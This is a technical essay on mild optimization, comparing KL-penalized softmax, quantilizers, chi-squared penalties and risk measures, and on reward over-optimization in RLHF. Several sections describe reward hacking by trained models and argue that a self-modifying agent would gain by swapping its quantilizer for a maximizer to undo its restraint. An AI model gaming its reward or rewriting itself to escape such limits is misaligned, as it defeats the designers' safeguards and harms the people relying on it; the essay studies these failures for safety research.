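So far only convenience favours KL divergence over other penalties, but decision theory offers an argument for it. In Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, a person has a best guess about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. They evaluate each choice by the minimum, over all probability distributions, of its expected utility plus a multiple of the KL divergence from that guess. Strzalecki (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that adding Savage's sure-thing principle to the axioms for variational preferences singles out this KL penalty.

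For an optimizer, the principle requires that if two objectives differ only on a set A of options, the values they share outside A don't affect which has the higher V. The entropic V satisfies this because E_ν[exp(βf)] is a sum with a separate term for each option, so the shared terms cancel in the comparison.

A quantilizer with q = 1/2 breaks it. Take four equally likely options, of which the last two are the same under both objectives.

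| Shared values | Score on (0, 3, shared) | Score on (2, 2, shared) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

The 3 is worth more to the quantilizer when it can be paired with a good second option. This is hard to call a mistake, since the quantilizer has to spread its probability over half of ν. The sure-thing principle is closely related to the earlier requirement that the ratio between two options' probabilities must not depend on what else is available, and it has the same weakness when options are near-duplicates.

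Certainty equivalents give another way to derive V. A certainty equivalent of f is the sure value c for which φ(c) = E_ν[φ(f)], where φ is an increasing function. Föllmer and Weber use a 1931 result by Bruno de Finetti to show that the entropic measures, including the plain average, are the only certainty equivalents that satisfy the shift axiom.

Hansen and Sargent also defined a version with a limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty, which Strzalecki calls constraint preferences. According to Strzalecki, economists use the penalty in applications because it is easier to work with mathematically. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a model of the economy, but it gives a designer no reason to prefer a penalty.

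A recent result covers softmax and quantilizers together. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, characterize the risk measures of the form

V(f) = min over m of (m + E_ν[ℓ(f − m)]),

where f is the loss and ℓ is a convex function. In finance, m is cash that a firm pays in advance, and ℓ penalizes the part of the loss that the cash doesn't cover. With ℓ(z) = max(z, 0)/q, V is the quantilizer's score. On the options 0, 1, 2 and 3 with q = 1/2, for instance, m = 2 gives 2 + 2·(1/4) = 2.5. With ℓ(z) = (exp(βz) − 1)/β, V is the entropic measure.

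If ℓ never decreases, V is monotone, and the corresponding penalty is the average under ν of a function of each option's density ratio r. For softmax, this function is r·log(r)/β. For a quantilizer, it is zero up to r = 1/q and infinite above that.

The new axiom behind this class is Fair-Coin Compensation. Suppose a regulator must assign two unequal losses to two institutions and tosses a coin to be fair. Each institution faces the added risk of getting the worse loss. The axiom requires that a side payment, agreed in advance and depending only on the coin, can make this added risk as small as we like.

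In optimization, this applies to an optimizer that chooses an option and can also influence a coin flip. The objective is f if the coin lands heads and g if it lands tails, so the optimizer can gain by biasing the coin towards the more rewarding objective. The axiom requires that there be some handicap that removes this gain when added to f and subtracted from g.

Blier-Wong and colleagues give an example with one loss of 0 and another that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Expected shortfall over the worst half requires a transfer of 1/2, and over the worst quarter a transfer of 1. The average of the two measures fails the axiom because no single transfer works for both. In the optimizer's terms, a rule that tosses its own coin to choose between quantilizing with q = 1/2 and q = 1/4 gains at least 1/12 from biasing the other coin, whatever the handicap.

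Fairness is an appealing reason to adopt the axiom for two institutions, but it doesn't apply to a single optimizer. The only remaining reason is convenience, since the axiom lets one calculate the penalty option by option. Mixtures of quantilizers violate the axiom, and nothing seems wrong with them as mild optimizers.

Within the class, though, choosing between softmax and quantilizers means choosing between an independence axiom and the scale axiom. The scale axiom leaves only quantilizers and mixtures of a quantilizer with a plain draw from ν, and the Prudence axiom of Wang and Zitikis then removes the mixtures. The independence axiom leads to softmax. It requires that if V(f) is at most V(g), the order stays the same when a fair coin mixes each objective with the same third one. The quantilizer in the table above violates this. It scores 3 on (0, 3) and 2 on (2, 2), but the order reverses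 after each is mixed with (0, 0). Blier-Wong and colleagues show that apart from the plain average, no member of the class satisfies both the scale axiom and independence. Softmax with a KL budget obeys the scale axiom, but it isn't a quantilizer or one of these mixtures, so it falls outside the class.

### Measuring the amount of optimization

A penalty measures how far an optimizer has moved from ν, so it might also measure how much optimization took place. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel also took an axiomatic approach to measuring optimization. Their measure takes a utility function, a default distribution, and the distribution that someone's action achieves. Appel's axioms instead hold a rule fixed and vary the objective.

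They wanted the measure to be continuous and not to depend on the zero or unit of utility. It should be zero if expected utility stays at the default level, and increase with the expected utility achieved. It should also be linear, so that the measure of a coin toss between two results is the average of their measures. They proved that only expected utility itself, with its zero at the default level and some choice of unit, meets these requirements, so the measure adds nothing to the utility function.

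Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up linearity. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance, measured by KL divergence, that would have achieved a result at least as good, so an action that changes a lot without improving the result doesn't count as more optimization. In effect, this finds the smallest budget that allows a given score, while a budget optimizer finds the best score within a given budget. Since a budget optimizer adjusts to any change of units, the amount of optimization doesn't depend on the unit of utility.

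Garrabrant's disturbance, however, is KL(ν, p), the expected logarithm of ν(x)/p(x) under ν, which reverses the order of the arguments in softmax's penalty. With two options worth 0 and 1 that are equally likely under ν, the order makes little difference at moderate scores. A score of 0.731 requires a divergence of 0.120 in Garrabrant's order and 0.111 in softmax's. A score of 1 requires only 0.693 in softmax's order but an infinite divergence in Garrabrant's, because p then gives zero probability to an option that ν can produce.

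If we use Garrabrant's KL as a penalty with price 1/β, the optimizer chooses

p(x) = ν(x)/(β(λ − f(x))),

where λ is a number above the best value, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. This falls off much more slowly than softmax as options get worse, so even very poor options keep some probability. When all options are equally likely under ν, this penalty is a multiple of −Σ log p(x), plus a constant. It is therefore the example that Hofbauer and Sandholm used, and with four or more options no noisy maximizer behaves this way. Reversing two arguments thus turns a rule that noise can produce into one that it can't.

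### Should higher stakes mean harder optimization?

The remaining reason to prefer convex risk measures is distrust of the scale axiom, which was also the original reason for introducing them. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) adds another objection to the axiom. Unless a coherent measure is as strict as the worst case, a regulator who uses it can't be sure in advance that the risk limit will restrain investors. If a profitable position needs no capital, an investor can multiply it without limit.

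The financial objections don't apply to optimizers. An optimizer chooses a distribution over options, and it can't choose a million times that distribution. More importantly, dropping the scale axiom has the opposite practical effect. A convex measure lets a bank's capital grow faster than its position, which makes the bank more careful with large positions. For an optimizer, the same inequality means that V grows faster than the stakes, because as the stakes rise, the penalty matters less and the optimizer moves further from ν.

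A designer might well want more restraint when more is at stake, but no penalized maximizer can provide it because, as shown above, such a rule never optimizes less when f grows. Its most cautious option is to obey the scale axiom, which keeps the distribution's expected f the same at every scale. Satisficing does become milder as the stakes rise, which is one reason neither kind of risk measure describes it.

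The usual argument for the scale axiom, that utility has no natural unit, is weaker than it looks. Someone who converts ratings from points to tenths of a point can convert β as well. Softmax then makes the same choices, and V comes out ten times as large, as it should. The scale axiom also requires the optimizer to behave the same when the differences between options are actually ten times as large, measured in the same units.

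That demand is reasonable if we have only f to compare the differences with, as when a trained scoring model's ratings have an arbitrary scale. If we know how large the errors in f usually are, we can measure the differences against them, and whether the demand is still reasonable depends on whether the errors grow with the ratings.

The scale axiom fits a forecaster whose estimates of construction costs are typically off by 20%, because doubling the size of every project doubles both the differences between projects and the errors, so the estimates are no more informative than before. The axiom doesn't fit the earlier example, where ratings are typically wrong by about five points whatever their size, so an optimizer should follow them more closely when they are further apart. Penalizing KL divergence at a fixed rate makes the optimizer do this.

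Both examples assume that a large difference in ratings mostly reflects a real difference. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high rating may be a sign of a mistake, yet softmax with a fixed temperature favors the option with that rating most strongly.

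## Which errors in the objective does each optimizer guard against?

How closely an optimizer should follow its ratings depends on how the ratings might be wrong. An optimizer that maximizes expected f minus a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution ν behaves as if it were guarding against the worst errors of a certain kind in f. The theory of risk measures shows which kind of error each penalty implies.

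### Infrafunctions

An agent that maximizes the expected value of an ordinary objective never needs to randomize. The value of a mixture is the average of the values of its options, so a mixture can be the best choice only if every option in it is equally good. Appel introduced infrafunctions to describe agents that would prefer to randomize. An infrafunction assigns a value to each distribution over options, not just to each option. It must be concave, so a mixture of two distributions is worth at least the average of their values.

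*Infrafunctions Proofs* shows that any such evaluation is a worst case over objectives. Apart from a continuity condition, a function U of the chosen distribution μ is an infrafunction exactly when there is a set G of objectives such that

U(μ) = min over g in G of E_μ[g].

(In some cases the minimum can be approached but not reached.) Suppose two options have values 1 and 0 under one possible objective, and 0 and 1 under the other. Each option is worth 0 in the worst case, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 1/2 under either objective. The bettor at Ellsberg's urns had the same reason to toss a coin, though the bettor was uncertain about the probabilities rather than the objective.

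### From penalties to errors

Let g be the true objective, so that f − g is the amount by which f overrates each option. A designer who counts on f and receives g is like a bank whose loss in each state is f − g. For a convex risk measure, the smallest penalty on a distribution was the largest expected loss, under that distribution, on any acceptable position. In the optimizer's terms, an overestimate h is acceptable if V(h) ≤ 0, and the penalty is

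α(μ) = max over h with V(h) ≤ 0 of E_μ[h].

Writing h as f − g and subtracting both sides from E_μ[f] gives

E_μ[f] − α(μ) = min over g with V(f − g) ≤ 0 of E_μ[g].

The left side is what a penalized optimizer maximizes. The right side is an infrafunction, the worst true value of μ over all objectives whose overestimates are acceptable. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the same relation for reinforcement learning and a broad family of penalties, and describes the penalty as an imaginary opponent who alters the rewards within set limits.

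If the errors are too large to be acceptable, the shift axiom still gives a guarantee. Suppose V(f − g) is some positive number c. Then g + c meets the condition, so g itself is worth at least V(f) − c. In general,

expected true value ≥ V(f) − V(f − g).

The optimizer's choice doesn't depend on c, so a designer who doesn't know how large the errors are can still run the rule, but can't say what it guarantees.

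The table applies this to the 100 plans from the first section. The plan rated 100 is overrated by 200 points, and the other ratings are correct.

| Rule | V(f) | V(f − g) | Guaranteed true value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from ν | 50.5 | 2 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 75.5 | 4 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/5 | 90.5 | 10 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Best-of-5 | 83.8 | 9.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
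| Softmax, β = 0.02 | 58.6 | 21.5 | 37.1 | 61.6 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 95.9 | 195.4 | −99.5 | −27.0 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 200 | −100 | −100 |

The third column gives a different measure of the same error for each rule. For the maximizer, it is the largest overestimate. For a quantilizer, it is the average overestimate over the fraction q of ν where overestimates are largest. For best-of-5, it is the expected largest overestimate among five draws. The guarantees for these three rules are exact here because the overrated plan is also the top-ranked one. Softmax does better than its guarantee because the guarantee also covers errors that would hurt it more, such as smaller overestimates spread over many of the top plans.

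Hill climbing and satisficing with a fixed threshold aren't in the table because no penalty, and therefore no set of errors, explains their choices.

A quantilizer's assumption is strange if taken literally, without any allowance c. With q = 1/5, the 20 largest overestimates among the 100 plans would have to average at most zero. If one plan were overrated by 200 points, the other 99 would have to be underrated by more than ten points on average. The assumption makes more sense as a way of measuring errors than as a belief someone might hold.

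### What softmax assumes

For softmax, V(h) is (1/β)·log E_ν[exp(βh)], so the condition V(f − g) ≤ 0 becomes

E_ν[exp(β(f − g))] ≤ 1.

Appel asked what kind of uncertainty about a utility function would make an agent use softmax, and didn't know the answer. Brekelmans and colleagues had published this condition the year before. They trace the idea of an opponent to earlier work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee on single decisions.

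In the earlier example, the objective rates two equally likely options 0 and 1, and V is 0.620 when β = 1. Under the worst acceptable error, the objective overrates the option rated 1 by 0.380 and underrates the option rated 0 by 0.620. Both options are then truly worth 0.620, so the optimizer gains nothing by changing its probabilities, as one would expect when both sides of a game play as well as they can.

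Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent gets 5 points for reaching a reward and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the reward, the worst change makes the step towards it less valuable and the steps towards the water more valuable. The opponent has to offset reductions in one place with increases elsewhere.

A year earlier, Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had described a similar set of rewards for agents that receive a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of their actions. With n actions, entropy is log n minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the bonus and the KL penalty lead to the same choices. But the extra constant makes the promised value higher by log(n)/β, and a higher promise covers fewer errors. The condition becomes

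the sum of exp(β(f − g)) over the options ≤ 1.

No option may then be overrated, and even a perfectly accurate f fails the condition, because each option adds 1 to the sum. Brekelmans and colleagues also point out that, with this form, a stronger bonus can seem to make an agent less robust. Measuring divergence from a reference distribution removes both oddities.

Eysenbach and Levine focused more on changes to the agent's surroundings than on errors in its rewards. In one test, they trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal and then added an obstacle. The robot trained with standard reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with the entropy bonus used many routes and often got around it.

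Softmax's condition allows only modest overestimates of rare options. An option x with probability ν(x) can be overrated by at most log(1/ν(x))/β, however much the other options are underrated. With β = 1, an option with a one-in-a-million chance under ν can be overrated by at most 13.8 points.

### Errors of a limited size

Another way to describe the errors is to limit their typical size. Appel considers all true objectives g with

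(E_ν[|f − g|^p])^(1/p) ≤ ε.

Here p is an exponent, not a distribution. Mathematicians call this set the Lp ball of radius ε around f. With p = 1 it limits the average error. With p = 2 it limits the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, and with p = ∞ it limits the largest error. Appel's theorem gives the penalty and the best distribution for each p.

| p | Penalty on μ | Best distribution |
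|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε times the largest density ratio | ν restricted to options worth more than a threshold b |
| 2 | ε times the root-mean-square density ratio under ν | Above b, proportional to ν(x)·(f(x) − b) |
| ∞ | ε for every distribution | All probability on the best option |

The first row describes a quantilizer and the last describes a maximizer. For the rows in between, the best distribution is proportional to ν(x)·max(f(x) − b, 0)^(p − 1), so a higher p favors the highest-rated options more strongly.

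*Infrafunctions Proofs* gets the penalty from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the expected overestimate under μ by the size of the error times the size of the density ratio. It argues for the best distribution only at "a physics level of rigor", by observing that moving a little probability from one option to another must not help. One can complete the argument for finite p by asking what the worst true objective looks like. Suppose every option rated above b is really worth only b, and the other ratings are correct. No distribution can then be worth more than b. This error uses up the whole allowance ε if

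E_ν[max(f − b, 0)^p] = ε^p.

With b set this way, Hölder's inequality also shows that the distribution in the theorem is worth at least b under every objective in the ball, so b is the highest true value that anyone can guarantee.

On the 100 plans, the average error is 2. The 20 plans rated above 80.5 exceed it by a total of 200 points, or 2 points per plan over the whole set, which equals the average error. So b is 80.5 and the optimizer quantilizes with q = 1/5, the best fraction in the original example. If the bad plan is worth −10,000, the average error is 101 and b is −50.5, which is below every rating, so the optimizer correctly draws from ν.

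With p = 2, the designer knows instead that the root-mean-square error is 20. Then b is 51.2, the top plan is about four times as likely as under ν, and the average true value is 76.0. The guarantee is much lower than 80.5 because a root-mean-square error of 20 also allows an error of 20 points on every plan.

The quantilizer's q in this theorem changes with the scale of the ratings. If the ratings ran from 10 to 1,000 and the average error were still 2, the optimizer would take only the top six plans. The optimizer's penalized value therefore violates the scale axiom, so its risk measure is convex but not coherent. A fixed q suits errors that grow in proportion to the ratings, like those of the construction forecaster.

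### Hidden costs and heavy tails

MIRI presented quantilizers as an error-tolerant framework for software agents, and a bound by Taylor quantifies this tolerance. Suppose each option has a hidden, nonnegative cost. No option's density ratio exceeds 1/q, so a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of a draw from ν. On the 100 plans, the hidden cost averages 2 under ν, so with q = 1/5 the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10. Conversely, any rule that guarantees this bound for every possible cost must keep each density ratio at or below 1/q, because the whole cost might fall on a single option. As shown earlier, no rule with this cap scores higher than the quantilizer.

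The guarantee depends on how safe the reference distribution ν is. If one in a million draws from ν causes a disaster, one in a thousand draws from a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 might cause one.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such bound. Suppose one option has a one-in-a-million chance under ν and a cost of 1,000,000, and the others cost nothing, so the average cost under ν is 1. A rule that returns this option 1% of the time and otherwise draws from the rest of ν has a KL divergence of about 0.08, but its expected cost is 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.92 has a KL divergence of at most about 0.08, and its expected cost is at most 1.09.

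Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can have this weakness. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to earn high rewards. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the original model, which corresponds to ν. They show that if the reward has a heavy tail under ν, some policies earn arbitrarily high expected reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If the true value has a light tail and only the errors are heavy-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the original model.

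A distribution has a heavy tail here if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If f − g has a heavy tail under ν, E_ν[exp(β(f − g))] is infinite for every positive β. V(f − g) is then infinite too, so softmax's guarantee gives no finite bound at any temperature.

Their construction puts a total probability proportional to 1/t on the options with errors above t. Suppose a share 1/t³ of ν is overrated by more than t points, for every t above 1. Raising the probability of those options to 10/t increases the expected overestimate by about 15 points at any large t. The KL divergence is 0.15 for t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. If the errors were normally distributed, a change with a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the expected overestimate by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

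In the same example the average overestimate under ν is 1.5, so a quantilizer's expected overestimate is at most 1.5/q. The rules therefore need different things from the errors. A quantilizer needs the average overestimate to be finite, and the optimizer with p = 2 needs a finite average square. Softmax needs a light tail, and a maximizer needs a limit on the largest error. (On a finite option set all of these are finite, but they can be too large to be useful.)

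A bound on costs doesn't guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues also study a rule that draws from ν among options rated above a threshold. For a given ν, raising the threshold amounts to quantilizing with a smaller q. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back towards the average under ν as the threshold rises. Options then pass a very high threshold because of their errors, and their true values are ordinary. If the errors are independent and have a sufficiently light tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

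So the tails of actual reward models matter. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token strings with each of two open reward models, and scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that returned the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13, so it would be a very poor way to exploit the reward model.

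This seems to conflict with the scaling-law experiments on reward models, which found that stronger optimization eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors are not independent of the true value. For instance, if only options of ordinary quality can be misjudged, strong selection finds ordinary options with large errors, even when the errors have a light tail and average zero. A KL penalty may not help in that case either, so they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

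Capping the reward would also remove the heavy tail, but their counterexample is an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give the agent no incentive to account for the full size of the largest gains and losses.

### Chi-squared penalties

The case p = 2 has become a practical alternative to KL penalties. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (r − 1)² under ν, where r is the density ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is the right penalty for a learned reward model, because developers fit the model to answers drawn from ν and can therefore make its mean squared error small there. The chi-squared divergence shows how much of this accuracy carries over to another distribution. By the p = 2 case of Hölder's inequality,

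expected error under μ ≤ (root-mean-square density ratio) × (root-mean-square error under ν).

With a penalty of λ per unit of chi-squared divergence, the optimal density ratio is max(f − b, 0)/λ for some threshold b. Appel's theorem gives the same form, although its threshold may differ for a given objective. If ratings lie between 0 and R, the density ratio is at most 1 + R/λ, whereas a KL penalty with the same weight allows ratios up to exp(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

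Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between four answers. Under ν, a safe answer worth 1/2 has probability 1/2, two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each, and a worthless answer has the rest. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the reward model has to learn which is which from n pairs of answers. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their values.

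In that case, a KL penalty with weight 0.1 puts 60% of the probability on the worthless rare answer, and the average true value is 0.20, below the 0.255 from a plain draw from ν. A chi-squared penalty with the same weight puts 3.5% on that answer, and the average true value is 0.48. The comparison doesn't depend much on the weight, since the best possible weight gives an average of about 0.42 with KL and 0.49 with chi-squared.

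A second paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), shows that the p = 2 penalty is roughly the right size. It considers any method that draws answers from a language model and rates them with an imperfect reward model. When a comparison policy's root-mean-square density ratio is at least 4, no such method can guarantee a loss relative to that policy of less than a quarter of the ratio times the reward model's root-mean-square error. With ε set to the error bound, Appel's p = 2 optimizer always loses at most twice the product of the ratio and the error, which is eight times the lower limit. It can lose up to the product once because the comparison policy's rating may be too low, and once more because of the penalty for copying that policy.

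Best-of-n reaches the best possible rate if n is well chosen and the comparison policy has a strict cap on its density ratio. It falls short of that rate under weaker conditions and gets worse when n is too large.

### Experiments on reward over-optimization

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested a chi-squared method, χPO, against direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with an implicit KL penalty. χPO changes one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty, and keeps the KL penalty for technical reasons. Each method trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize texts, and GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with a baseline. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's summaries better, averaged over three runs.

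| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well in the first row, which is the standard setting for DPO. But χPO also tolerates long training with a weak penalty, where DPO fails almost completely. Part of this advantage comes from χPO staying much closer to the original model at the same penalty weight. The experiment gives developers a good reason to use χPO when tuning is difficult, but little reason to expect better results after careful tuning.

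The 2025 paper tested best-of-n on tasks that included GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With one reward model, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the rewards of the chosen answers kept rising. The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws many answers and accepts or rejects them at random to approximate the chi-squared optimum. Its accuracy didn't fall as n grew, because beyond a certain n it stopped selecting for higher rewards. As with χPO, the benefit is largest for someone who doesn't know the right amount of optimization in advance.

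More recent experiments suggest an alternative to penalizing the distribution. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters for 500 or 1,000 steps. It compared no regularization, a KL penalty, a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference model, and gradient regularization, which discourages steep gradients and uses no KL penalty.

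Without regularization, the models usually improved only modestly on their starting point. With the KL penalty they did reasonably well, beating the reference answers between 16.9% and 52.8% of the time, depending on the set-up. Resetting the reference sometimes worked better, and it did slightly better than gradient regularization with the strongest reward model, which was the hardest to exploit. In separate mathematics training, unregularized models focused too much on the formatting part of the reward, and their accuracy suffered. Gradient regularization prevented this. Because gradient regularization depends on the path of training, not just the final distribution, we can't use the link between penalties and errors to work out which errors it guards against.

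### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The usual objection to preparing for the worst is that the worst is unlikely, and restraint is indeed wasted if errors are unrelated to ratings. Suppose one of the 100 plans, each equally likely, is overrated by 200 points. The maximizer then averages 98, and the quantilizer with q = 1/5 averages only 88.5. But errors tend to collect at the top of a ranking, as the first section explained. How strongly they do so is an empirical question, and the worst-case rule assumes the most unfavorable answer.

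A Bayesian would average the possible true objectives, weighted by their probabilities. This average is itself an ordinary objective, so the best response is to maximize it. That is reasonable if the probabilities are reliable, since the average already accounts for likely errors. The case for an infrafunction is that people often can't say how likely each error is, and a maximizer would exploit any mistake in their guesses.

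As a compromise, one reader of Appel's post suggested judging each distribution by its average score over the worst 10% of possible objectives. This is expected shortfall again, applied to uncertainty about the objective. It is also an infrafunction, because it equals the worst case over all reweightings that make no objective more than ten times as likely as before. So a designer using this framework can choose how pessimistic to be and doesn't have to prepare for the single worst possibility.

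Concavity can express a willingness to compromise between different goals rather than pessimism, as Scott Garrabrant reads it. For example, the geometric mean of the expected values of two positive objectives is an infrafunction, and maximizing it is a standard way to settle a bargain between two parties.

### Where does the error bound come from?

Another reader objected that every guarantee here assumes a limit on the errors under ν, and that establishing this limit is most of the difficulty. The direct method is to draw options from ν, have people judge them carefully and compare the results with f. This can measure ordinary errors but not rare, enormous ones. If one option in a million is overrated by a million points, the average error is at least 1, but a sample of 1,000 options will miss it 99.9% of the time.

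The work on chi-squared penalties avoids this problem by assuming that true rewards lie between 0 and R, so a one-in-a-million option can add at most R/1,000,000 to the average error. This assumption is plausible for the quality of a summary, but for disasters it rules out the main concern, which is that some options may be far worse than anything on the usual scale.

A designer can also choose ν so that the bound is easier to believe. If ν describes how people act in a familiar setting, experience gives some evidence that disasters are rare. But a narrow ν excludes good options that people would never try. For a new kind of agent, measuring how safe ν is requires running it many times and letting its most dangerous behavior occur.

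Even with a correct bound, the result may be more cautious than necessary. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, explains that any average can mislead, because a reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons people have made while optimization concentrates where its errors are large and positive. The review names the question of when a proxy is safe to optimize as one of the field's most important open problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts, since a high reward isn't enough.

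The set of possible errors can include larger errors for some options than for others. The reader who objected to the bound also proposed drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and allowing much larger errors beyond them. In the simplest version, f may overrate every option outside the boundary by a further fixed amount. This is equivalent to subtracting that amount from f for those options and then quantilizing as before.

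## Does an optimizer keep holding back over many steps?

Every rule so far applies to a single choice. An agent that acts over many steps can change its plans or rewrite the procedure it uses to choose, and either could undo its restraint.

The usual worry is that any safety method that relies on randomness will fail once the agent is capable enough to redesign itself. This worry rests on Proposition 1 in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, the earlier point that an agent with an ordinary objective never needs to randomize, since a mixture can be optimal only if every option in it is. On the 100 plans from the first section, a quantilizer with q = 1/5 scores 90.5 and a maximizer scores 100. An agent whose only objective is expected f, and that can edit its own code, gains 9.5 points by replacing its quantilizer with a maximizer.

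Satisficing has a similar problem. *Mild Optimization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists Stuart Armstrong's 2011 argument that satisficers want to become maximizers. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, and becoming a maximizer usually is, because a maximizer does at least as well on the same objective. "Want" is a bit strong, since the satisficer would accept other good options just as readily. But sometimes becoming a maximizer is the only option that is good enough. Suppose a satisficer needs an expected 9 points and faces a coin toss. On heads it gets 8 points, and on tails it is first offered 9 points and gets 10 if it refuses. As a satisficer it would accept the 9, so it expects only 8.5 points. If it becomes a maximizer before the toss, it would refuse the 9, so it expects 9 points.

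MIRI answers that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. A quantilizer draws from the top fraction q of ν rather than looking for ways to raise expected f. If building a maximizer has a one-in-a-million chance under ν, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 therefore builds one with probability at most one in 100,000, however high the f value of doing so. This is a good answer for a single draw, but repeated quantilizing needs a further argument.

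### Plans that change midway

A valuation is time-consistent if, whenever one plan will look at least as good as another at the next stage no matter what happens before then, it also looks at least as good now. Expected shortfall isn't time-consistent.

For example, suppose a bank owns an asset, and the market is equally likely to rise or fall next month. If it rises, the bank gains $100. If it falls, the bank can either sell at a loss of $60 or hold on, in which case it is equally likely to lose $100 or nothing. The table compares expected shortfall over the worst half of outcomes with the entropic risk measure at β = 0.01.

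| Measure | When | Risk of holding | Risk of selling | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | In advance | 50 | 60 | Hold |
| Expected shortfall | After a fall | 100 | 60 | Sell |
| Entropic | In advance | 10.8 | 9.1 | Sell |
| Entropic | After a fall | 62.0 | 60 | Sell |

In advance, the worst half of outcomes consists of everything that can happen after a fall, so holding has an average loss of 50 in that half. After the fall, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is just the loss of 100, so the bank changes its decision even though nothing unexpected has happened.

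A quantilizer does the same thing with its own choices. Suppose an agent steps left or right and then takes one of two further steps, and all four plans are equally likely under ν. Both plans that start with left are rated −100, and the two that start with right are rated 100 and 0. With q = 1/2, an agent that quantilizes once over whole plans goes right and then takes either further step with equal probability, so the plan rated 100 is twice as likely as under ν. If the agent quantilizes again after going right, it always takes the plan rated 100, which makes that plan four times as likely as under ν.

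### Why softmax is consistent

Let V₁(f) be the penalized value of the remaining steps once the agent has taken the first one. Time consistency requires

V(f) = V(V₁(f)),

so the agent can work backwards, replacing each first step's continuations with a single number. Cialenco (2016) identifies the corresponding condition for risk measures with the dynamic programming principle.

For softmax, exp(βV₁) is the average of exp(βf) over the continuations of a given first step. Averaging exp(βV₁) over the first steps gives the average of exp(βf) over all plans, so computing the value in two stages gives the same result as computing it all at once. The ratio between two plans' softmax probabilities depends only on their ratings and their probabilities under ν, so ruling out other plans doesn't change it. Applying softmax again midway therefore gives the remaining plans the same probabilities as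 the original softmax distribution conditioned on the steps already taken.

This works only if the agent rates each first step by its penalized value rather than its score. Suppose going left leads to a rating of 0 or 2, going right leads to a rating of 1 either way, and all four plans are equally likely under ν. With β = 1, softmax over whole plans goes left with probability 0.607. The penalized values of left and right are 1.434 and 1, and applying softmax to them also gives 0.607. Applying it to the scores, which are 1.762 and 1, would give 0.682. Mellowmax, the replacement for the softmax score in reinforcement learning, is the same penalized value, so it also has this property.

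Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that, under a few conditions, the only time-consistent risk measures are the entropic measures and their two limits, the average loss and the worst possible loss. The measures must obey monotonicity and the shift axiom, depend only on the distribution of payoffs, and require some capital for any position that might lose money and can't gain any. The theorem doesn't assume convexity, which would only exclude negative values of β. Of the time-consistent measures, only the two limits are coherent.

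The proof starts with a fair bet that wins or loses a small amount. Exactly one entropic measure, counting the limits, requires the same capital for this bet as the measure in question. Time consistency then fixes the capital for any long series of such bets, even if the bank decides when to stop based on the results so far. As the bets get smaller, a stopped series can approximate the payoff distribution of any position. Since the measure depends only on that distribution, it must agree with the entropic measure for every position.

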